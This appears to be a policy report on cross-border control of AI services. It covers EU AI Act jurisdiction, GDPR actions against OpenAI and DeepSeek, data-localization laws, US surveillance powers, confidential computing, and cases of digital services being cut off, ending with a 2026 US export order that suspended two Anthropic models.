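The European Commission's *Recital 22* justifies the output rule with a case of outsourcing. Suppose a bank in Porto pays a firm in São Paulo to rank job applicants, and the firm uses an AI system in Brazil. Nobody has sold or operated the system in the EU, yet its ranking affects who gets an interview in Porto. The output rule keeps the bank from avoiding the act by sending the work abroad, and it gives both the São Paulo firm and the maker of its software duties under EU law.

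The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, but the article doesn't require that intent. The difference would matter to a firm whose client passed a report on to a Lisbon office without telling the firm. Recitals guide judges but don't bind them, so how far the rule reaches will depend on the courts.

The Lisbon accountant's provider sells to her directly, so the act covers the provider even without the output rule. Her question about a lease is not a high-risk use. The duties that matter for her fall on makers of general-purpose models, who must document their models and have a policy on copyright. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents.

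The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The dates below come mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
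| August 2026 | The act in general, including the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; a duty on certain older systems to mark AI-generated content |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services |
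| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

The high-risk rules would therefore not apply to the Porto bank's outsourced hiring for another year. The Omnibus had postponed their start date from August 2026.

The European Commission handles most enforcement against large providers. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Omnibus also gave it sole charge of AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own model. Portugal's regulators will therefore have little say over the big chatbots. Many national authorities also weren't ready. This summer, a Future of Privacy Forum review named eight countries that had notified the Commission of their contact point or were about to, and Portugal was not one of them.

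### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored the service at the end of April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to training on their data.

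In December 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, announced a 15 million euro fine against OpenAI, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. Without examining the alleged violations, the court ruled that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

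OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary while the Garante was still investigating. The GDPR gives the lead role in cross-border cases to the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment, so a provider can change its regulator by opening an office. The annulled fine was the only final GDPR enforcement action against generative AI in Europe, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI had changed the service within a month of the emergency order, but three more years of proceedings ended with no penalty.

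DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, reacted differently. When the Garante asked what data it collected and where it stored it, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but many people in Italy could still use the website. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so an Italian firm could run the model on its own computers without sending data to China.

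### Enforcement without local assets

Courts in one country generally won't enforce another country's administrative penalties, so a European fine on a company with no property or income in Europe is mostly symbolic. The big American providers do have property or income there. The accountant pays Anthropic Ireland, and a European authority could collect from that company's bank account or from what its customers owe it.

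The AI Act also tries to give every foreign provider a point of contact in the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before selling a general-purpose model in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 22* sets out the same duty for high-risk systems. The representative keeps documents and answers the regulator, so the provider can't claim it never received a notice, but appointing one doesn't give the regulator assets from which to collect a fine. A provider that refuses to appoint a representative is also hard to punish.

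When a provider won't cooperate, a regulator can give orders to companies and people within its jurisdiction. App stores can remove an app, and internet companies can block a website, though users can get around a block with a virtual private network. Rules on customers are more effective when the customers are businesses. The Porto bank has staff, a license and a supervisor, so a rule that forbids it to use a noncompliant AI system works even if the provider ignores the regulator. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company that builds a product on someone else's model can also report suspected violations by the model's maker, and it may know more about them than the regulator does.

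The strongest measure is to block the service. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. OpenAI's behavior in 2023 suggests that a provider will make substantial changes to keep access to a large market. The threat is weaker coming from a small country, or from any country whose firms have reorganized their work around the service, because blocking it would hurt the country's own economy.

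### Three kinds of data-localization law

Governments that doubt their power over computers abroad can require companies to keep data on domestic ones. These localization laws differ in how much they require, and only some affect where an AI model runs.

Some data localization rules require a local copy. India's accounting rules for companies, as amended in 2022, require a daily backup of electronic books on a server physically located in India. The main set of books may be abroad, and a company can send its ledger to a model in Oregon for inference as long as the backup stays in India.

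Some countries ban sending data abroad, usually with exceptions. China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle large volumes of personal data, to store that data in China and pass a government security review before exporting it. Since March 2024, a company outside critical infrastructure has needed the review once it exports data on a million people in a year, or sensitive data on 10,000. It needs no approval for non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000. Putting a customer's details in a prompt to a foreign model counts as an export, so the law pushes companies above the thresholds to run inference in China, although it doesn't mention AI.

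The third approach is to require local processing. Australia's My Health Records Act 2012 forbids the operators of the national health-record system from holding records, or processing or handling the information in them, outside Australia unless the information identifies nobody. If an operator wanted an AI model to summarize patients' records, the model would have to run in Australia. An American cloud company's data center in Sydney would satisfy this rule, because the rule applies to where the data center is, whoever owns it.

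A law that requires local data storage may still allow processing abroad. India's central bank has required payment companies since 2018 to store payment data only in India, but its guidance lets them process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy and return the data to India within a day. A foreign AI model could in principle process the data in that time. Many existing laws do affect inference abroad, however. The OECD counted about 100 localization measures in 40 countries in early 2023, and more than two-thirds of them combined local storage with a ban on sending data out. Bowler Smith and Le argue that requiring a provider to keep its machines in a country may also give that country grounds to tax the provider.

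### American orders for data abroad

Storing data locally doesn't determine who can access it, because a foreign company may still manage the data and be subject to orders from its own government. Singh and Sengupta use the term data sovereignty for the stronger condition, in which a country also controls the technology that stores and processes the data.

In the United States, the CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft had argued that an American warrant didn't extend to Ireland, but the act requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the country. If Anthropic stores the accountant's lease on a rented machine in Frankfurt and can retrieve it, a valid warrant covers it just as if the machine were in Oregon. The law can also apply to a European company that does enough business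 in the United States to come under American jurisdiction.

A warrant concerns a particular criminal investigation and needs a judge's approval. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes how providers contest some orders, narrow them and fight the secrecy rules that may keep a customer from ever learning of a disclosure. Since 2017, Justice Department guidance has favored asking a business customer directly before going to its cloud company. But Microsoft's transparency report for the second half of 2025 still records content handed over from a European business customer's account. Such disclosures may be rare, but the published figures can't show whether they are, because providers may report national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay.

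The EU's GDPR, by contrast, doesn't recognize a foreign order for personal data unless the order rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The United States has CLOUD Act agreements in force with the United Kingdom and Australia but not with the EU. A provider served with a US warrant for a Portuguese customer's data may therefore have to break either American or European law.

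Intelligence agencies have used a broader power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let them require American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. A special court approved the general procedures once a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies choose targets by phone number or email address, so the accountant's messages could be collected if she writes to a target. A provider that stores customers' conversations with an AI model very likely counts as a service provider under this law.

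Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders to providers stay in force until they expire, and the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Providers can challenge an order in that court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress passes a new law, agencies would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

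*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that some members of both parties, including the senior Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets. Much of the debate is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Such a warrant would not protect foreigners abroad, who would be much better off if the law stayed lapsed. Even then, American agencies could still tap networks abroad without any provider's help under Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981.

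### Schrems, Latombe and transfers to the United States

These powers have made transatlantic data transfers legally uncertain for more than a decade. The GDPR lets personal data go freely to a country outside the EU if the European Commission decides that the country protects the data adequately. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has struck down two such decisions for the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, in cases that the Austrian activist Max Schrems started. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) says that in both cases the court found that US surveillance did not meet EU standards on privacy and redress.

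President Biden answered with Executive Order 14086 in 2022. It limits American surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and it set up a review court to which Europeans can complain. On that basis the Commission adopted a third decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing among other things that the review court was not independent. The General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025.

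The judgment offers less security than it might seem to, because the judges assessed American law as it stood when the Commission made its decision in 2023. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) calls the framework politically fragile. A president can repeal the executive order at any time, and Chavez adds that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it harder to protect officials such as the review court's judges from the president.

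Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025, and the case was still pending in July 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists Ireland and the United States as parties alongside the Commission. If he wins, companies would probably return to using standard contracts, as they did after 2020. Each company would then have to judge whether American law undermines the contract's promises. This would matter a lot to the accountant's provider, which by default may run her request in the United States.

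### Encryption, and why inference is the hard case

A provider can't hand over data it doesn't have. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected. Encryption similarly limits what a provider can disclose from stored files. If an accountant keeps her leases on Amazon's servers but only she has the key, Amazon can be forced to produce only scrambled text.

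Inference breaks this protection, because the model has to read the lease to answer a question about it. Her software can encrypt the lease on its way to the data center, but the provider's system decrypts it before the model turns it into tokens. The text is then readable in the memory of a machine that the provider or its cloud company controls, and anyone who can order that company to record the text can obtain it. Some methods can compute on text without decrypting it, but they have been far too slow for large models.

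A provider can promise to delete the text as soon as it has answered. Deletion helps protect the text from a later warrant, but a court may override the promise. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat records that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence.

Confidential computing uses hardware to try to keep data hidden from the owner of the machine that processes it. The chip encrypts a sealed part of its memory and keeps the key from the owner. Before sending the lease, the accountant's software requests a signed report from the chip on the program running inside. If it is the program she expects, her software encrypts the lease so that only the sealed area can decrypt it. The model processes the text there and encrypts its answer before sending it out.

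In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chips, the technique slowed most requests to language models by less than 7 percent, and the largest models hardly slowed at all. Chavez thinks the technique is closing the gap for inference but is not yet a complete answer.

Physical access is the main weakness. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD chips use to sign their reports. An attacker with such a key can make an unsafe machine look safe. Because the attack requires opening the server, ordinary hackers can't carry it out, but the company that runs the data center can, as can a government that is able to enter it. Customers also depend on American companies to design the chips and vouch for their signatures.

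The provider still writes the program that runs inside the sealed area. A government could order it to add code that saves copies of conversations, and the signed report would reveal the change only if someone independent had examined the code. Providers also scan conversations for misuse, and a flagged conversation that a human reviewer can open has left the protected area. With a well-built system, a government would have to demand a visible change to the software, which is harder to keep secret than a copy of a log file.

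### What localization costs

In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a pro-trade think tank, published a widely cited estimate of how much data rules adopted or proposed in seven economies would reduce their output. Its economists used past relationships between regulation and productivity to estimate how much the rules would raise costs in industries that depend on data, then put the results into a standard model of world trade. The estimated losses ranged from 0.1 percent of GDP in India to 1.7 percent in Vietnam, with 0.4 percent in the EU and 1.1 percent in China. These figures probably overstate the cost of localization, because the rules studied also included privacy measures such as consent requirements.

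A 2021 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, compared countries by an index of how strictly they regulate data. Over five years, a one-point rise on the index was associated with a 7 percent fall in trade volume, 2.9 percent lower productivity and 1.5 percent higher prices in industries that use data heavily. Strict countries differ from open ones in many other ways, so data rules may not have caused all of these changes.

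A 2025 study by the OECD and the WTO is more useful for weighing costs against benefits because its model also accounts for trust. In the model, world GDP falls by about 4.5 percent if every country closes its borders to data. It falls by about 1 percent if every country drops its data rules altogether, because people trust foreign digital services less. Rules that let data cross borders with safeguards produce the best outcome in the model.

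All these estimates predate the widespread use of AI, and none measures the cost of local inference. One clue is that Anthropic charges 10 percent more for US-only inference. The US is probably the cheapest case because most AI chips are there.

Localization would cost smaller countries more, because their chips would stand idle more often. Suppose a cluster serving customers around the world is busy 20 hours a day, and one serving only Portuguese offices is busy 8. The local cluster does two-fifths of the work for the same money, so each answer costs two and a half times as much. In the bookkeeper example, the cost of running the model would rise from 20 to 50. That is still half the bookkeeper's cost, so localization wouldn't save his job, but it would reduce the gain from automation from 80 to 50.

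In a country without AI chips, a law requiring local processing would in effect ban the use of AI on the data it covers. The government would have to exempt AI from the law, pay for a data center or let its firms go without AI for that data. The big cloud providers had AI chips in only 33 countries at the time of the Oxford census.

### Does localization achieve its aims?

**Privacy from foreign governments.** If the accountant's lease stays in Portugal, Germany can no longer order a data center in Germany to hand it over. The United States can still demand it if an American company controls the machine. Localization might even make American spying easier in one respect. American agencies generally need a legal process to obtain stored messages inside the United States, but abroad they may tap networks under Executive Order 12333 without involving a court. Localization also makes it easier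 for the customer's own government to obtain the data, which may be the greater danger for a journalist or a dissident. To keep data from the US government, a customer needs a provider outside American control or encryption that protects the data even during inference. Localization laws require neither, though sovereign clouds try to provide both.

Localization has a better case when the aim is to give domestic regulators access to data. American law generally forbids providers to give the content of customers' communications directly to foreign governments, except under agreements like the one with Britain. A Portuguese prosecutor has to ask through diplomatic channels, and an American review panel found in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average. If a local company holds a copy, the prosecutor can order the company to produce it. India's backup rule gives its authorities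 that access at little cost and leaves companies free to use foreign AI. For AI work, the copy would need to include the prompts and answers, so that an auditor could see what the accountant's model received about a lease and how it answered. The copy would still not show why the model gave that answer, and inspecting the model requires the provider's cooperation wherever the data are stored.

AI services that run on local machines keep working when an undersea cable breaks or another host country shuts a data center. Local machines don't help if the provider withdraws the model everywhere, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. A legal requirement to process data locally can also make ordinary service less reliable, because it bars the provider from sending requests abroad when local machines are busy. If service is cut off, a local copy of the data is more useful than local machines.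 An accountant who still has her clients' books can take them to another provider or go back to hiring a bookkeeper.

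## How digital services have been cut off across borders

A provider may stop serving foreign customers because a government has sanctioned them or restricted exports of the product, or because the provider itself has decided to stop. The reason largely determines how many people lose the service, how much warning they get and whom they can appeal to.

### Sanctions, export controls and the provider's own terms

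Sanctions apply to a named person, company or institution. American sanctions mostly rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and Chavez explains that American firms may not do business with anyone the Treasury has blocked under it. The Treasury can fine a firm that breaks this rule by mistake, and people who break it deliberately can go to prison. A listing normally takes effect at once, because a warning would give the target time to move its money.

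The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sometimes issues licenses that ease the effects of a sanctions listing. Under OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025), Americans had about a month to wind down dealings with people listed on June 5, 2025. A listed person can petition OFAC for removal or sue in an American court, and OFAC's *Counter Narcotics Designations; International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2025) includes a license for legal services to make that possible.

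Export controls let the US Commerce Department bar the supply of American technology by destination, by use, by named customer or by the user's nationality. It can act without notice, and Chavez points out that this includes revoking an existing license "in whole or in part". The exporter usually applies for any new license, so a foreign customer depends on its supplier to argue the case. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies.

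In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, whose software most of the world's chip designers use, to stop supplying China without a license. Chinese designers could not buy new software or get technical support from the three companies for about five weeks, until the department withdrew the restriction in early July as part of a trade truce.

A provider can also end a service under its own contract, which sets the notice period. A customer who objects can sue for breach, often in a court the provider chose. The same applies to governments that buy cloud services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* explains that the company's standard terms, which prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians, apply to Israel's defense ministry as they do to any other customer. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI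 services for a unit of the ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

If the US Treasury sanctioned the Lisbon accountant, she would lose every American provider but her competitors would keep theirs. If her provider stopped selling in Portugal, all its Portuguese customers would have to switch to another provider. An export control on advanced models could cut Portugal off from every American provider in a single day.

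### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to JusticeInfo, which cites an Associated Press report from May 2025.

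Microsoft (2025) responded that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists the same. When a member of parliament asked the British government what the case meant for its own use of Microsoft, ministers cited the company's denial and declined to comment further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025).

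British MPs raised the case again in February 2026. Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that cutting Khan off had been "the ICC's decision", since every customer switches its own users on and off (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate. Chavez writes that the correction followed reports that the company had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose service entirely.

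Microsoft's 2025 statement may still be literally true, because the court as a whole never lost its service. But if the reports are right, the court had little choice. Microsoft had a reason to press the court, because a company that supplies email to an organization also supplies everyone with an account there, so a sanction on one man could have cost the whole court its email.

The International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software by late September 2026 to reduce its dependence on the company before wider American sanctions, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). European suppliers are also exposed to American sanctions. ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided cloud and secure email services, dropped its contracts with the court for fear of them, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи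 с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). The United States can sanction foreigners who give material support to a sanctioned party, and few small companies could survive losing their American customers, suppliers and banking links.

On October 9 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on Mr. Sanctions' compliance blog, reports that the listing blocks all ICC property in American possession and that the United States had already sanctioned 17 people under the same order. *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that American companies have six months to end their business with the court. The Dutch government has discussed using the EU's blocking statute, which can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called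 this the "nuclear option".

The International Criminal Court can so far still get American software despite US sanctions. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign* (2026), a notice that also covers an unrelated case, lists a separate license for telecommunications and enterprise software. The license lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining such software for the court and has no end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), in which the Russian state agency Sputnik relays a report from the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. However, OFAC can withdraw the license at any time, and the court had already given up Microsoft by the time the license was issued.

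### An American company, an EU sanction and an Indian refinery

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in Gujarat with about 8 percent of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of Nayara. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the company's Outlook email and Teams accounts.

Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. But Microsoft has a large business in Europe, including Irish companies that EU sanctions bind directly. A fine there could far exceed its earnings from one Indian customer. A user country therefore has to consider the laws of its provider's home country and of every other place where the provider has a lot to lose.

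Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had cut off its access to its own data and to software it had paid for, without warning. Meanwhile, it moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. On July 30, before the court had ruled on the merits, Microsoft told the judge that it had restored the service. Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about keeping the service running.

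The lawsuit probably helped, but Microsoft never explained publicly why it reversed its decision, so the case doesn't establish that an Indian court could have forced it to. The case also doesn't clearly show how much harm losing office software does. The refinery kept working at a reduced rate, but news reports attributed the reduction to trouble selling and shipping its fuel under the sanctions.

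### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, became a main means of communication for Ukraine's army soon after Russia's invasion in 2022. That September, Ukraine asked the company to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off working coverage, then corrected the account to say that there had been no coverage there.

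A second episode is still in dispute. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region, also in the fall of 2022, and that soldiers lost contact with their units. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023, the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, acknowledged that it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

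Chavez notes that none of these limits required an order from Washington. Ukraine could appeal only to SpaceX and had no ready substitute for Starlink at the front. In 2023 the US Defense Department signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which put part of the relationship under a written agreement instead of one man's judgment. But Ukraine wasn't the customer, so it still depended on the Americans to enforce the agreement.

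### Chinese users of American models

OpenAI had never officially offered its service in China, but many Chinese developers reached its models through other countries. In June 2024 the company emailed some of them to say it would block traffic from unsupported regions starting July 9, about two weeks later. Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and other Chinese companies immediately offered free tokens and help switching to their own models. Microsoft said there was no change to its separate service, through which eligible businesses in China could use OpenAI's models.

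In September 2025, Anthropic, which already excluded customers in China, also began excluding companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operated. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group lost access even though Singapore is a supported country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The announcement included no transition period.

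Both companies were applying their own terms, although these were in line with US policy on chips. Whether a company or a government cuts off a service affects the remedy, even if a foreign customer may not care about the difference. No government had issued an order, so no licensing office could have granted the Singapore subsidiary an exception.

Some companies also got around the exclusions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models. A determined company can apparently evade a geographic block for a while, but an accounting firm or a hospital can't rely on false accounts because it has to sign contracts and pass audits.

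### News in Canada

In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which required the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced the same day that it would remove news in Canada before the law took effect. Meta began the removal on August 1. Canadians could no longer see or share posts from news outlets, Canadian or foreign, on either platform.

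Meta removed news throughout Canada but left other content in place. It said news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it lost little by removing it. The removal mainly hurt publishers. The Media Ecosystem Observatory in Montreal estimated after a year that Canadian news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Readers could still go to the outlets' own websites, but many small local outlets had relied on Facebook to reach them.

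Canada did not repeal the law, and Meta's block was still in place two years later. Google, also subject to the law, agreed in November 2023 to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year for an exemption. An AI provider that objected to a new tax or a data-localization rule could also withdraw its service, but whereas Meta blocked only news, a minor part of its service, the AI provider would be withdrawing its main product and losing all its revenue in the country.

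### Outages as accidental tests

Accidental cloud outages affect customers whom no government would choose to punish, so they provide evidence not available from deliberate cutoffs. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, an automated system at Amazon Web Services left a blank entry in the internet's address book for DynamoDB, one of its databases in Northern Virginia, so other programs could no longer find the database. Amazon fixed the entry in under three hours, but the failure had spread to services that launch new virtual machines and distribute traffic, and full recovery took about 14 and a half hours in all.

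The outage interrupted Snapchat, Roblox, Signal, Venmo, Coinbase and Amazon's own Alexa. In Britain, customers had trouble reaching Lloyds and Halifax banks and the tax authority's website. The AI search service Perplexity also went down. British users depended on Virginia because some of Amazon's worldwide functions run there and the apps they used had been set up to run there. Companies could have kept running by duplicating their systems in another region or with another cloud company, but many had judged this too expensive for such a rare event.

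A similar test came in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service failed worldwide. Microsoft blamed a dormant software defect, made worse by Teams traffic and reduced server capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* (2026). In the Science and Technology Committee's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026), the British MP Chi Onwurah complained that the government could not tell her committee how much it spent on digital services or with whom. Without those figures, a government can't easily work out what a deliberate cutoff would stop.

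### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Who lost what | Notice | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US sanctions on one person | One person's email | Talks with the court from February | No reported return |
| Nayara, 2025 | EU sanctions on one company | A company's email and Teams | None, according to Nayara | About 8 days |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | US export control | New sales and support for Chinese designers | None | About 5 weeks |
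| Starlink, 2022–23 | SpaceX's decision | Military use in certain places and on drones | None known | Varied, partly disputed |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Enforcement of its own terms | Developers in China and other unsupported places | About 2 weeks | Ongoing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Change to its own terms | Companies majority-owned from unsupported regions | None | Ongoing |
| Meta, 2023 | A Canadian law | News on two platforms, nationwide | About 40 days | More than 2 years |
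| AWS, 2025 | Software fault | Online services in many countries | None | About 14.5 hours |

The length of a cutoff seems to depend on how much the provider loses by it. Meta could leave news off its platforms for years because it earned little from news, whereas Amazon was losing customers' trust by the hour. Microsoft had reasons similar to Amazon's for restoring Nayara's service. Milward told the British MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers "would not have a business for very long". That describes a provider's incentives fairly, but those incentives have little effect once a government threatens it with penalties.

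Customers coped best when they could switch providers. Nayara had a new email supplier within days, and Chinese developers had several domestic models to choose from. Switching would be harder for a firm whose work depends on one provider's tools and stored files, and harder still if an order covered every provider of comparable models. Some European governments are trying to switch before they are forced to. Chmura (2026), in *European Tech Sovereignty and the Security Risks of Decoupling*, reports that France has ordered 2.5 million civil servants to stop using Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027 and that Austria's armed forces have moved 16,000 workstations from Microsoft Office to free software. But video calls and word processing are among the easiest services to replace, and Chmura finds that defense ministries mostly prefer to keep American systems under tighter local control.

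None of the cases in the table deprived a whole economy of an essential input for weeks. Sanctions and contract terms target particular customers, so other firms in the country carry on. The chip-design software was essential to one industry, but its customers could generally keep using copies already installed on their own machines. Outages do affect whole economies, but the provider's engineers work to end them, and customers can postpone a day's work.

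The EU banned sales of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies in December 2023, and Microsoft began cutting off their access to its cloud services the following spring. But Western suppliers had been leaving since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the companies had had time to find substitutes or pirated copies. The war and the other sanctions also make it nearly impossible to isolate what losing the software cost.

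There has been no general test of a cutoff, partly because governments and providers avoid cutoffs that would lose them large markets or allies. The cutoffs on record are mostly ones that did little harm to whoever imposed them. Their mild effects are a poor guide to what would happen if a country lost AI services that its firms used for much of their office work. Even the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the first American export control to pull a working AI model off the market, covered only two models.

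## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, blocks most requests that could help someone break into a computer system. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Anthropic had switched off both versions by the night of Friday, June 12.

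A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, caused the suspension. Anthropic now needed a license to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But the requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, according to the company's own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

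On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign staff. Quartz (2026) reports that the list had roughly 100 organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), based on the letter itself, reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he dropped the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

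| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | All customers | Selected Glasswing partners | All customers |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers | All customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Approved US organizations | All customers |
| From July 1 | All customers, at first only through Anthropic's own services | Approved US organizations, with talks under way about others | All customers |

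### A private letter to one company

American exporters normally consult published rules, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to see whether they need a license. An "is-informed" letter adds a license requirement for one company, confidentially and without warning. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the bureau can send these letters without the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications go through, according to S&P Global (2026). In this case, Anthropic announced the order itself, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

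Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other was a rule for cases where a product might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about those services. The firm knows of no precedent for using such grounds to require a license for all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Portuguese.

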